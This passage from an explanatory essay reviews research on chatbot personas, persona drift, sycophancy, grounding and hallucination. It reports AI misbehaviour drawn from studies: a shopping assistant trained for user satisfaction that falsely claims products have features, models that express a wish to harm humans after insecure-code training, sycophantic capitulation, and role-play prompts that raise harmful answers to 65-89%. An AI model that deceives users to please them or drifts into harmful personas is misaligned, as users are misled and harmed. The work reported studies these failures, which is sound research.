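Later training does not seem to change such continuations much. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested models after each stage of post-training by giving them toxic openings to complete. Toxicity rose slightly after training on example responses, some of which were toxic, and fell slightly after preference training, where the rejected response was usually the more toxic of the two responses. None of the changes was statistically significant.

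### The assistant as a character

The idea that a chatbot is a character written by a language model predates the evidence for it. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus compared a base model to a simulator that can run many characters without being any of them. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that people should describe chatbots as role-playing, so that words like "believes" apply to the role and not to the network. In "the void" (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that developers had described the assistant in so little detail that the model had to guess what it was like.

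In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) credit these writers and develop the idea into something closer to a theory. They propose that a model learns to portray the people and characters in its data during pretraining, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about this character, because the model adjusts towards the sort of person who would give that response.

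Their best evidence comes from the side effects of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it began to express a wish to harm humans in conversations on unrelated topics. A model trained on the same code, but with requests that explicitly asked for insecure code, did not. The code suggested a malicious author only when the request hadn't asked for it to be insecure. In a version of GPT-4o that had changed in this way, other researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

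If this is right, a model can retaliate without being trained on retaliation, as long as its context or a set of training examples makes a spiteful character plausible. Marks and colleagues expect assistants to express frustration with users unless developers train them not to, because a person in the assistant's position would.

The theory is hard to refute. When a chatbot makes a mistake no human would make, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues say that the network was portraying the character but lacked the ability to do it accurately. That is plausible for letter counts, but the same explanation could be given for most errors. They say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

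### Measuring drift from the assistant

Researchers can test a theory of characters more easily if they can locate the character inside the network. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their average hidden states. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. This gave them a direction in the hidden states, and a reply's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model currently is.

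As one would expect, the traits least like the default assistant in Llama 3.3 70B were ones that can feed a quarrel, namely edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant. Traits that can calm a quarrel, such as patient, diplomatic and supportive, were among the most like it.

The direction already exists in base models, before post-training. When the researchers pushed base models along it, the models more often completed "My job is to" in the voice of a therapist or consultant, and base Gemma less often described itself as anxious, impatient or stubborn. Post-training could therefore select a patient, professional character that the base model could already produce, as the persona view says.

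To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, for up to 15 turns. The three models being tested stayed within the assistant's range in coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, not on the model's previous position. That fits poorly with the steady accumulation in the worked example, although the latest message also reflects what came earlier in the conversation.

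Drift affects how often a model gives harmful answers. The researchers first asked a model to play a role and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Prompts that combined a harmful question with a suitable role got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the question alone.

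They also tested the effect of holding the model in place, by changing the hidden state $h$ at several layers:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\tau$ is a floor. If the floor is 5 and the state's component along $v$ is 3, the formula adds 2. If the component is already above 5, nothing changes. Applying the floor cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that the state's position along $v$ affects what the model writes.

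The messages that caused drift in the simulated conversations included ones in which users disclosed distress, demanded that the model reflect on itself, or asked it to write in a particular voice. The task in the parking study resembles the last of these, so ChatGPT may have been far from its usual character before anyone swore. None of the simulated conversations was designed around a user who insults the model, so it is unknown whether insults cause the same drift.

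### Sycophancy as a rival explanation

Preference training is another reason a chatbot might adapt to its user. It rewards replies that people like, and people tend to like agreement, so it can make a chatbot sycophantic. But few raters would prefer a reply that insults them, so we would expect a sycophantic chatbot to answer an angry user with concessions and apologies.

Assistants do often respond that way. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that preference-trained assistants give in to a user's objection even when the user is wrong. In their own sample of 53 genuine apologies, 30 deflected without fixing anything, though some of these may have been polite refusals.

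Sycophancy comes partly from next-token training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified two groups of attention heads behind agreement with a user's claim in Llama 3.1 8B, one in earlier layers and one in later layers. Of the ten strongest heads in each group, seven of the early ones and nine of the late ones were also among the strongest in the base model. Tuning mainly amplified the early group, whose ten strongest heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the chat model. So the tendency to agree existed before post-training, which strengthened it. The base model could have learned it from text like the Reddit replies.

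| Observation | Continuing the text | Pleasing the user |
|---|---|---|
| Base models match style more than tuned ones | Predicted | Not predicted |
| GPT-3 and DialoGPT side with offensive comments | Predicted | Not needed, as neither had preference training |
| Heads behind agreement are stronger after tuning | Explains why they exist | Explains why they grew |
| Assistants apologise to angry users | Fits, if the context resembles a help desk | Predicted |
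| Bing insulted users who corrected it | Fits, if the context resembled a quarrel | Contradicts it |
| Grok joined in with extremist posts | Fits | Fits |

The two explanations combine most easily when the user is angry at someone else. If someone rages about a neighbour, a reply that abuses the neighbour may both match the tone and please the user. The explanations also combine in banter, because a user who enjoys trading insults will prefer a chatbot that trades them. They predict different replies when the user attacks the chatbot itself.

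### Base and chat versions under pressure

The closest comparison of base and chat models under pressure measured expressions of distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks, many of them impossible, and rejected every answer, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with lines like "WRONG! This is pathetic." A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for frustration or despair. After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with Google's Gemma 3 27B had reached a score of 5 or more. For models other than Gemma and Google's Gemini, the figure was below 1%.

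Gemma's outbursts were full of apology and self-reproach rather than attacks on the user. When an automated interviewer provoked several open models with dismissals and threats, Gemma's replies showed the most fear, depression and frustration, but not the most anger. The closest thing to a retort came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote "I will not respond to 'Wrong' or 'Incorrect' messages".

To find out where this distress came from, Soligo and colleagues took 20 distressed replies by Gemma, cut them off partway, reworded them, and had base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue each one 50 times. The base models behaved similarly to one another. When the opening was still neutral, 2% of the base Gemma's continuations became highly distressed, compared with 6% for the chat version and none for the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo. Post-training strengthened the tendency in Gemma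 and weakened it in Qwen and OLMo, so its effect depends on what the developers did.

Further training on 280 pairs of calm and distressed replies cut Gemma's rate of high distress from 35% to 0.3%. But when the researchers started the retrained model near the end of an extreme outburst, 38% of its continuations were still highly distressed, about the same share as for the base model. The training made outbursts much less likely to start but did little to stop one already in the context. Something similar may have happened in Bing's long sessions.

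There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on insults. Studies of rude prompts usually measure something else. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), for example, tests whether rudeness changes a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A direct test would give the base and chat versions of one model the same conversations, with and without insults aimed at the model, and count hostile replies separately from distressed ones. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) already includes instructions for a judge model that describe both kinds of reply, but it counts them as a single failure.

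The experimenters would also have to compare a forum quarrel with a help-desk log, since the next-token account predicts insults mainly in the quarrel. If sycophancy dominates, apologies should become more common in both settings with each round of preference training. A rise in insults during this training would fit neither explanation and suggest that the raters or the reward model had scored replies higher for standing up to the user.

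## Would contact with the world stop the errors?

A person who isn't sure of the schoolteacher's birthday can ring the teacher and ask, but a base model has only ever received text. Some critics think this is the deeper reason chatbots state falsehoods. In their view, the models lack grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to that doesn't depend only on other words. This debate is mostly about meaning and truth, and has little to do with why models sound authoritative or mirror aggression.

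### Learning a language from its dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. This would be very hard for someone who already knew another language, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, using their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, because each definition would lead only to more unknown shapes.

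Harnad's solution begins with the senses. A learner first forms internal copies of what horses look like, which are enough to compare one horse with another. The learner then picks out the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. After learning "horse" and "stripes" in this way, the learner could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes a conversation with GPT-4, calls the sensory route direct grounding and the verbal route indirect grounding.

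Harnad was criticising programs that follow explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and he proposed neural networks with sensory input as part of the solution. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a similar problem arises for language models, which calculate with lists of numbers derived from text.

The dictionary argument is about meaning and does not show how often an ungrounded system will be wrong. For example, someone who knows no Chinese can copy a Chinese encyclopedia, and the copy will be as accurate as the original.

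### The octopus and the bear

The argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) does predict errors. The paper defines meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and argues that this relation cannot be learned from expressions alone.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place.

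The octopus does well at small talk. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because such replies followed similar messages in the past. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not help, because it can't connect the words "bear" and "sticks" with actual things. When they sent a similar message to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

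Later models do much better, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that they often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. These models trained on many descriptions of ropes, levers and bears, whereas the octopus had heard only two people's conversations. Bender and Koller could also reply that their argument covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. It would then apply to base models but have little bearing on the assistants people use, which are also trained on human feedback.

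Bender and Koller also warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. So even if the octopus in their thought experiment understood every word, it could still have false beliefs about bears.

### Indifference to truth

Another version of the criticism is about a speaker's attitude to truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't. Hicks and colleagues (2024), cited in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth.

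The case for calling chatbot output soft bullshit doesn't depend on whether chatbots have intentions. If they have none, they don't intend to tell the truth, and if they have some, their training gave them the aim of producing convincing text rather than telling the truth.

This applies equally to a chatbot's true statements, so it can't explain why some statements are false. A system can also be reliable without any concern for truth. A thermometer has no concern for anything, but its reading depends on the temperature. A chatbot's accuracy depends on whether the facts affect what it says in a similar way.

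*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) comes close to this view. Fisher says that a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. He argues that models can bullshit, but don't have to if they have suitable guardrails. The "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a crude form of this assessment, although they respond to familiar names rather than to whether an answer is true.

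Liang and colleagues propose a way to measure indifference. For each statement, they compare the probability $p$ that the model gives to its being true with what the model tells the user, scored as $y=1$ if it asserts the statement and $y=0$ if it denies it. Their index is

$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, $r$ is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts only the first and last, $r$ is 0 and the index is 1. A model that asserts the last two and denies the first two also gets 0.01, because its claims still depend on what it computes to be true, but in reverse.

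They then tested Llama 3 8B as a shopping assistant. The assistant had a table of product features, while the user could see only prices. The user asked for a feature, such as 5G, and the researchers varied the table's information about that feature for the cheapest product. They used another model to classify whether the reply stated that this product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the feature was present, before training for user satisfaction | After |
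|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant had the correct information both times, so missing evidence can't explain the increase. The probabilities the model gave when asked directly had not become similarly inaccurate. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

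On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the association between the table and the model's claims was 0.58 before this training and 0.27 after it. The model's claims depended on the facts to a fair degree, and the reward weakened that dependence. This result counts against the idea that training on text makes a chatbot completely indifferent to truth, though it comes from one small model that was rewarded for pleasing the user immediately.

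### How a text-only model's words could refer

Some philosophers dispute the claim that words learned only from text have no connection to the world. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand. In the other, a logic student called Luke texts it to someone just after reading it in a short, mistaken article.

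The ants have made no claim about anyone, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the theorem. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because experts can tell them apart.

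Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text has the same kind of history. Its words came from people who were talking about real things, and this may be enough for the model's words to refer, even if the model has no access to that history. They leave the question open, since the model's words might refer only if the model belongs to the community of speakers, and perhaps only if it has some minimal intention to use words as others do.

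Their example also shows that a sentence can refer to someone and still be wrong about him. Luke's sentence can be false only because it refers to Peano. If it referred to nobody, it would be as meaningless as the ants' pattern. Likewise, if chatbots' words referred to nothing, their output would be meaningless rather than false, so anyone who calls a chatbot's statement about a real person false is already treating its words as being about that person.

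### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that people mean by grounding. Here they are for the word "dog".

| Kind | What it connects the word to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements associated with dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What two people in a conversation both take "dog" to mean |
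| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another. To show that sensory data would not be enough, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A model trained on these recordings to predict the next few seconds of experience would have rich connections between words and sights, but, like a language model, it would receive only records of other people's contact with the world.

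In their view, a representation refers to something when it carries information from that thing and evolution or learning has given it the function of tracking that thing. Language models get this information through people's writing. This is also how most people know about enriched uranium, which they have never seen. Human feedback can then give the model the function. If raters reward answers for being true, the model's function is to state facts, and it fails at that function when it gives a false answer.

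How well this works depends on what the raters reward. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant was also trained with reinforcement learning, but rewarding it for satisfying users made its statements depend less on the facts. Raters who try to reward truth may still reward what seems true to them.

By Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a chatbot could be fully grounded in the referential sense and still hallucinate regularly. Similarly, an animal may often react as though a predator were near when there is none, because a false alarm does it less harm than a missed predator, but its alarm signal is still about predators.

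### Maps learned from text

Experiments show that text alone can teach a model some of the world's structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe work by Liétard and colleagues (2021), who used language models' representations of city names to estimate the cities' coordinates. All the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. After Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 how a few colour names map to numerical colour codes, it did well at giving codes for other colours.

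The clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. The researchers could still read the positions of the pieces from its internal state. When they changed that state, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

These results show that a next-token predictor can learn more than which words go together, but not that its representations refer to cities or game pieces. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that it is easy to find some mapping between any two sets of things, so a match in structure can't by itself determine what a representation is about. A map of this kind also wouldn't help a model get the schoolteacher's birthday right, because the date can't be worked out from the rest of the text.

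### Answers with and without search

If missing contact with the world causes hallucinations, models should err much less when they can search the web, look at pictures or read a document. The prediction needs care because these sources provide different things. Text from a public register would reveal the schoolteacher's birthday, but a camera in the street would not. Search gives a model more text, and Harnad's dictionary argument implies that more text can't solve the problem of meaning.

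Yet search can greatly reduce errors. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. GPT-4o without search got 38% right and about 61% wrong. SimpleQA is an easy test for a search engine because its question writers had to support their answers with web pages.

The improvement was smaller in law, where the answer is often not on any single page. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 questions to commercial tools that search legal databases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The rate was about 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's tool, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The tools may have used different underlying models, so search might not explain the whole difference.

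A chatbot may fail to find a page even when it is easy to find, and answer anyway. In March 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. They chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article among the first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer.

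A simple calculation shows why the policy on guessing still matters. Let $r$ be the chance that a search finds the answer, $a$ the chance that the model then reports it correctly, and $g$ the chance that it guesses when the search fails. If all such guesses are wrong, the error rate is

$$r(1-a)+(1-r)g$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.9 and $a$ is 0.95. A model that always guesses when the search fails is wrong 14.5% of the time. With the same search engine, a model that guesses after a tenth of failed searches is wrong 5.5% of the time.

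Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers models that search, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess after a failed search. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add that retrieval can introduce errors. The system may rank the wrong passages first, the model can take in only a limited amount of text, and its answer may depend only weakly on the retrieved passages. They also argue that retrieving more passages can dilute the useful ones.

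These tests are from 2024 and 2025, and the leading systems of late 2026 probably search better. The results still show that search removes many errors without giving a model any senses. That is hard to explain if missing senses are the main cause of the errors.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Models that accept images provide a more direct test of sensory contact. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked models whether particular objects appeared in photographs. Half the questions were about objects that did appear. For the other half, the researchers chose absent objects in three ways, and the choice changed the results considerably. The table shows how often InstructBLIP, the best model they tested, wrongly answered "yes".

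| How the researchers chose the absent object | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 18% |
| Among the most common objects in the whole collection | 30% |
| Among those that most often appear with objects in the photograph | 51% |

The model had the same photographs each time and recognised about 95% of the objects in them. It made more errors when the missing object was one people would expect to find. For example, a model might report a fork because there is a plate on the table. This fits the next-token account, because text that mentions a plate often mentions a fork. But photographs of plates often contain forks too, so the model could have learned the association from images.

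Mohsin and colleagues argue that language tends to dominate when developers train a model on text and images together, so the visual part of the network adapts less. If so, a picture may influence the answer less than the words around it. InstructBLIP is an old model, and its error rates may not be typical of current ones, but it shows that a model can receive an image and still describe what is usually present instead of what the image contains.

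OpenAI ran a more extreme test for the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, removing the images from questions about scientific charts. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Both models accept images and neither was given one, so the improvement came from GPT-5 being better at recognizing that the evidence was missing, or more likely to say so.

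### Summaries that contradict the document

Summaries are a good test of the grounding explanation because the model has all the evidence it needs. The software company Vectara asks models to summarise documents using only the text provided, then uses another model to check whether each summary contains anything the document does not support. In late 2025, Vectara switched to a harder set with longer documents. On that set, 3.3% of summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed the check, as did 13.6% of those by Gemini 3 Pro.

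Gemini 3 Pro was the more capable model, so the higher rate is surprising. One possible reason is that a model with more knowledge adds more from memory. The check counts such additions as errors even if they are true, so these rates don't measure how many summaries contain a falsehood.

On its older set, Vectara measured hallucination rates of 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.3% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made both from the same base model but trained R1 much more heavily to reason. Both models also had the same documents, so neither pretraining nor a lack of evidence can explain the gap. Later training is the likely cause, though the comparison doesn't show which part of it.

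Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors like these, which contradict the user's own prompt, from errors that contradict the training data or the outside world. Their example is a model miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The word is in the question, so a camera or a search engine would give the model no new information.

### A database that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers from a fixed database, does calculations and otherwise says "I don't know". It has no eyes, body or experience, and nobody would say that it understands chemistry, but it gives the right symbol for gold and never invents one. The program is a counter-example to the grounding explanation, because if a system can avoid hallucination without sensory contact, the lack of such contact can't be what causes hallucination.

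A defender of grounding can correctly reply that the program depends on other people's contact with the world. People checked the database, and somebody had to find out about gold before anyone could enter its symbol. This dependence matters most when facts change. A database that names the current prime minister will become wrong when a new one takes office unless somebody updates it, and the program cannot detect the error.

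But under that reply, contact can be second-hand, and a language model's training text also came from people who had dealt with the world. The database has two advantages over a language model. Somebody has checked each entry, and the program answers only when there is an entry for the question. A language model answers a question about the schoolteacher by the same process as one about Einstein, and it can check whether it has the fact only if it has learned to.

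In the reverse case, InstructBLIP received a photograph and still reported objects that weren't in it. Sensory input is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding false statements. Evidence about the particular question helps when a process makes the answer depend on it.

Access to evidence can remove an error when a reliable record exists, the system finds it and the model uses it. It can fix many mistakes about obscure people, recent events and publications, including most invented references, because a title can be looked up in a catalogue. A search could also find the schoolteacher's birthday if the register were online. If the register exists only on paper in a town hall, a search will find nothing, and the model can avoid a false answer only by declining to give a date.

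Even a system with perfect senses couldn't answer some questions correctly. Mohsin and colleagues use Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program will stop or run forever. They show that a model that always answers "stops" or "runs forever" must be wrong in infinitely many cases. Their proof allows only those two answers, so it doesn't rule out a model that avoids these errors by sometimes answering "I don't know".

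More evidence also does little about a reward for pleasing people, since Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant already had the facts in its table.

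## Can a model tell its own guesses from evidence?

Evidence corrects a mistake only if it outweighs the guess it contradicts. Reality-testing is the psychiatric term for checking one's ideas against outside evidence and telling the two apart, and some critics think chatbots can't do it. *Hallucinating a Self* (Hargadon, 2026) describes a language model as human storytelling "with the tether removed". A person who claims that the stove isn't hot can touch it and find out, but nothing similar corrects the model. Reality-testing concerns what a system does with the evidence it has, whereas the debate about grounding is mostly about where that evidence comes from.

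### Imagined or perceived

People sometimes can't remember whether they locked the door or only thought about locking it. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term reality monitoring for the ability to tell such memories apart. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry, says that people usually check the origin of a memory more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences.

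In one typical test, described in *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations* (Bentall, Baker and Havers, 1991), people thought up answers to clues and listened to pairs of words. A week later they saw their own answers mixed with words they had heard. Healthy people also make mistakes on such tests, and *Monitoring what is real* found that they mistook imagined things for external ones more often than the reverse. Schizophrenia and other disorders that cause hallucinations can impair the ability to tell imagined things from external ones, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Sorting Out What is Real* (2017).

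In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room. A chatbot that invents a birthday hasn't perceived anything, so some researchers prefer the word "confabulation". Patients with certain memory disorders confabulate when they fill a gap with a false memory, without meaning to deceive anyone. Farquhar and colleagues use the word for the arbitrary wrong answers that semantic entropy detects.

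"Confabulation" describes the output better than "hallucination" does, but that doesn't mean a similar process produced it. A patient usually confabulates after an injury or illness has damaged a memory that used to work. A base model that invents a birthday hasn't malfunctioned, because training favoured that behaviour. The comparison also gives no reason to think that a chatbot has experiences or an illness, or that people who hear voices are unreliable about ordinary facts.

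### How a model's words return as evidence

A model's own words are added to its context in the same form as a document or a user's question. Chat formats mark whose turn it is, so a chatbot can distinguish the assistant's words from the user's. But no marker shows whether the model had good grounds for a statement or sampling picked it at random.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, argue that models can mistake their own guesses for evidence. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. If the model then watches the expert open box 1, it can infer that the prize is there. If the model picks a box itself, its choice carries no information about where the prize is. But every record it has learned from ends with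 a prize, so it predicts a prize whichever box it picks.

The same thing can happen in text. Suppose the retired schoolteacher was born in either Ashby or Barton, and the model has no reason to favour one of them. Suppose also that people who write about someone's birthplace know it and get it right 99% of the time. If such a person has written "She was born in Ashby", Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{Ashby}\mid\text{a writer chose "Ashby"})=\frac{0.5\times0.99}{0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.01}=0.99$$

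Now suppose the model writes the sentence. It would have drawn "Ashby" half the time whichever town was the right one, so the draw changes nothing:

$$P(\text{Ashby}\mid\text{the model drew "Ashby"})=\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5}=0.5$$

Ortega and colleagues call a word that the model itself wrote an "intervention", a term from the theory of causation. Pushing a barometer's needle to "rain" gives no evidence about the weather, and in the same way, writing "Ashby" gives the model no evidence about the schoolteacher. But next-token training teaches a model only how to continue other people's sentences, so it will go on as if Ashby were 99% certain, perhaps by naming a school there.

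The mistake also affects how much later evidence counts. Suppose a user then mentions something that is four times as likely if she was born in Barton.

| | A knowledgeable writer chose "Ashby" | The model drew "Ashby" at random |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Ashby after the sentence | 99% | 50% |
| Probability of Ashby after the user's evidence | 96% | 20% |

The model should now think Barton more likely, but if it treats its own sentence like anyone else's, it will hardly change its estimate.

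A network could in principle avoid treating its own guess as evidence. It computed even odds just before it wrote the town, and its attention heads can still read that earlier state. But using that state to discount the town would increase a base model's training loss, because when the model was unsure during training and the text went on to name Ashby, Ashby was nearly always right. More training on similar text would only reinforce this.

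Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when the context already reveals the hidden fact. A model that has learned Einstein's birthday will write the correct date, so treating that date as evidence does no harm.

They also simulated a choice between five slot machines, one of which paid out most often. A program that didn't know which machine was best imitated an expert who usually chose it. When the program counted its own past choices as the expert's, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs of 20 rounds. When it learned only from the payouts, it chose the best machine nearly every time by the end of all three runs. Ortega and colleagues compare this correction to a mechanism in the brain, which sends a copy of each movement command to the sensory system. The copy helps people tell sensations they cause themselves from those with an outside cause, and may be why they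 can't tickle themselves.

### Training on the model's own output

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, apply the argument to a chatbot that guesses the author of a research paper. If it writes "Maxwell", it may then treat Maxwell's authorship as established. They propose training the model further on its own outputs, labelled with what actually happened, so that its training data includes many of its own wrong guesses.

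One test of this used a small network that learned to open a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings for ten switches were always the same, but those for the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts in the training data knew them. After imitating the experts, the network tended to predict that the lock was open once it had set the last switches, because the lock had opened when experts set them. The error in these predictions was 1.39, and training the network on its own games cut it to 0.18.

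The network's success rate at finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. It had learned when not to expect success, but nothing new about the hidden switches. If language models behave similarly, reinforcement learning should make them trust their own guesses less, since it trains them on their own responses. Douglas and colleagues did not test this on a language model.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory mixed support. The researchers could leave a model's first answer out of its context and measure its confidence with no record of that answer, which nobody can do with people. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had already given it, which matches the left column of the table. But they also gave too much weight to advice that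 contradicted them, which is the opposite of the table's prediction. Sycophancy may explain the second result.

### False reasons for a wrong answer

A model can also make a mistake and then support it with claims that it would reject if asked about them separately. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed this in ChatGPT and GPT-4, both now long out of date, with 500 yes-or-no questions written for each of three tasks. The models had to decide whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, whether any US senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular college, and whether a traveller could get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights.

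Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, so they had to choose an answer in a single step, although the questions need several steps of work. When they chose wrongly, they then generated false claims to support the answer. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is really 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues asked the same model about each supporting claim in a new conversation, GPT-4 answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

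| Task | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 64% | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |

Zhang and colleagues report that ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own errors on average and GPT-4 recognised 87%. (ChatGPT's average uses 69% for senators, but the reported counts, 98 of 153, come to 64%.) These figures may be too high, because the right response to a false claim was always "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well. The error rates are also weak evidence about general ability, because every question in a task had the same correct answer.

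GPT-4 rejected the factors when asked about them separately, so missing knowledge can't explain why it gave them. Next-token prediction can, because a sentence denying that a number is prime usually continues with its factors. But the original answer was wrong because the model had too little computation available before its first word. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. In the few cases where GPT-4 still went wrong, it recognised about 95% of its false claims afterwards.

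### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that errors can spread even when the model has no earlier claim to justify. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's totals were wrong.

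The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right, so carrying a wrong total forward does not explain the drop. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on turn 100 after a history without errors, but they also got worse as errors increased.

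A history full of mistakes is evidence that the writer makes mistakes, so a model that continues the text accordingly will make more of them. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a drift towards a personality that makes errors. Similarly, a model that infers a combative speaker will write more insults.

Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also point out that the models worked out each turn afresh, without referring back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also reduced the effect in models without reasoning, which gives the second explanation some support. Telling models to check their answers did not completely remove the effect.

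Something similar may happen in ordinary conversations. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover.

### Recognising one's own words

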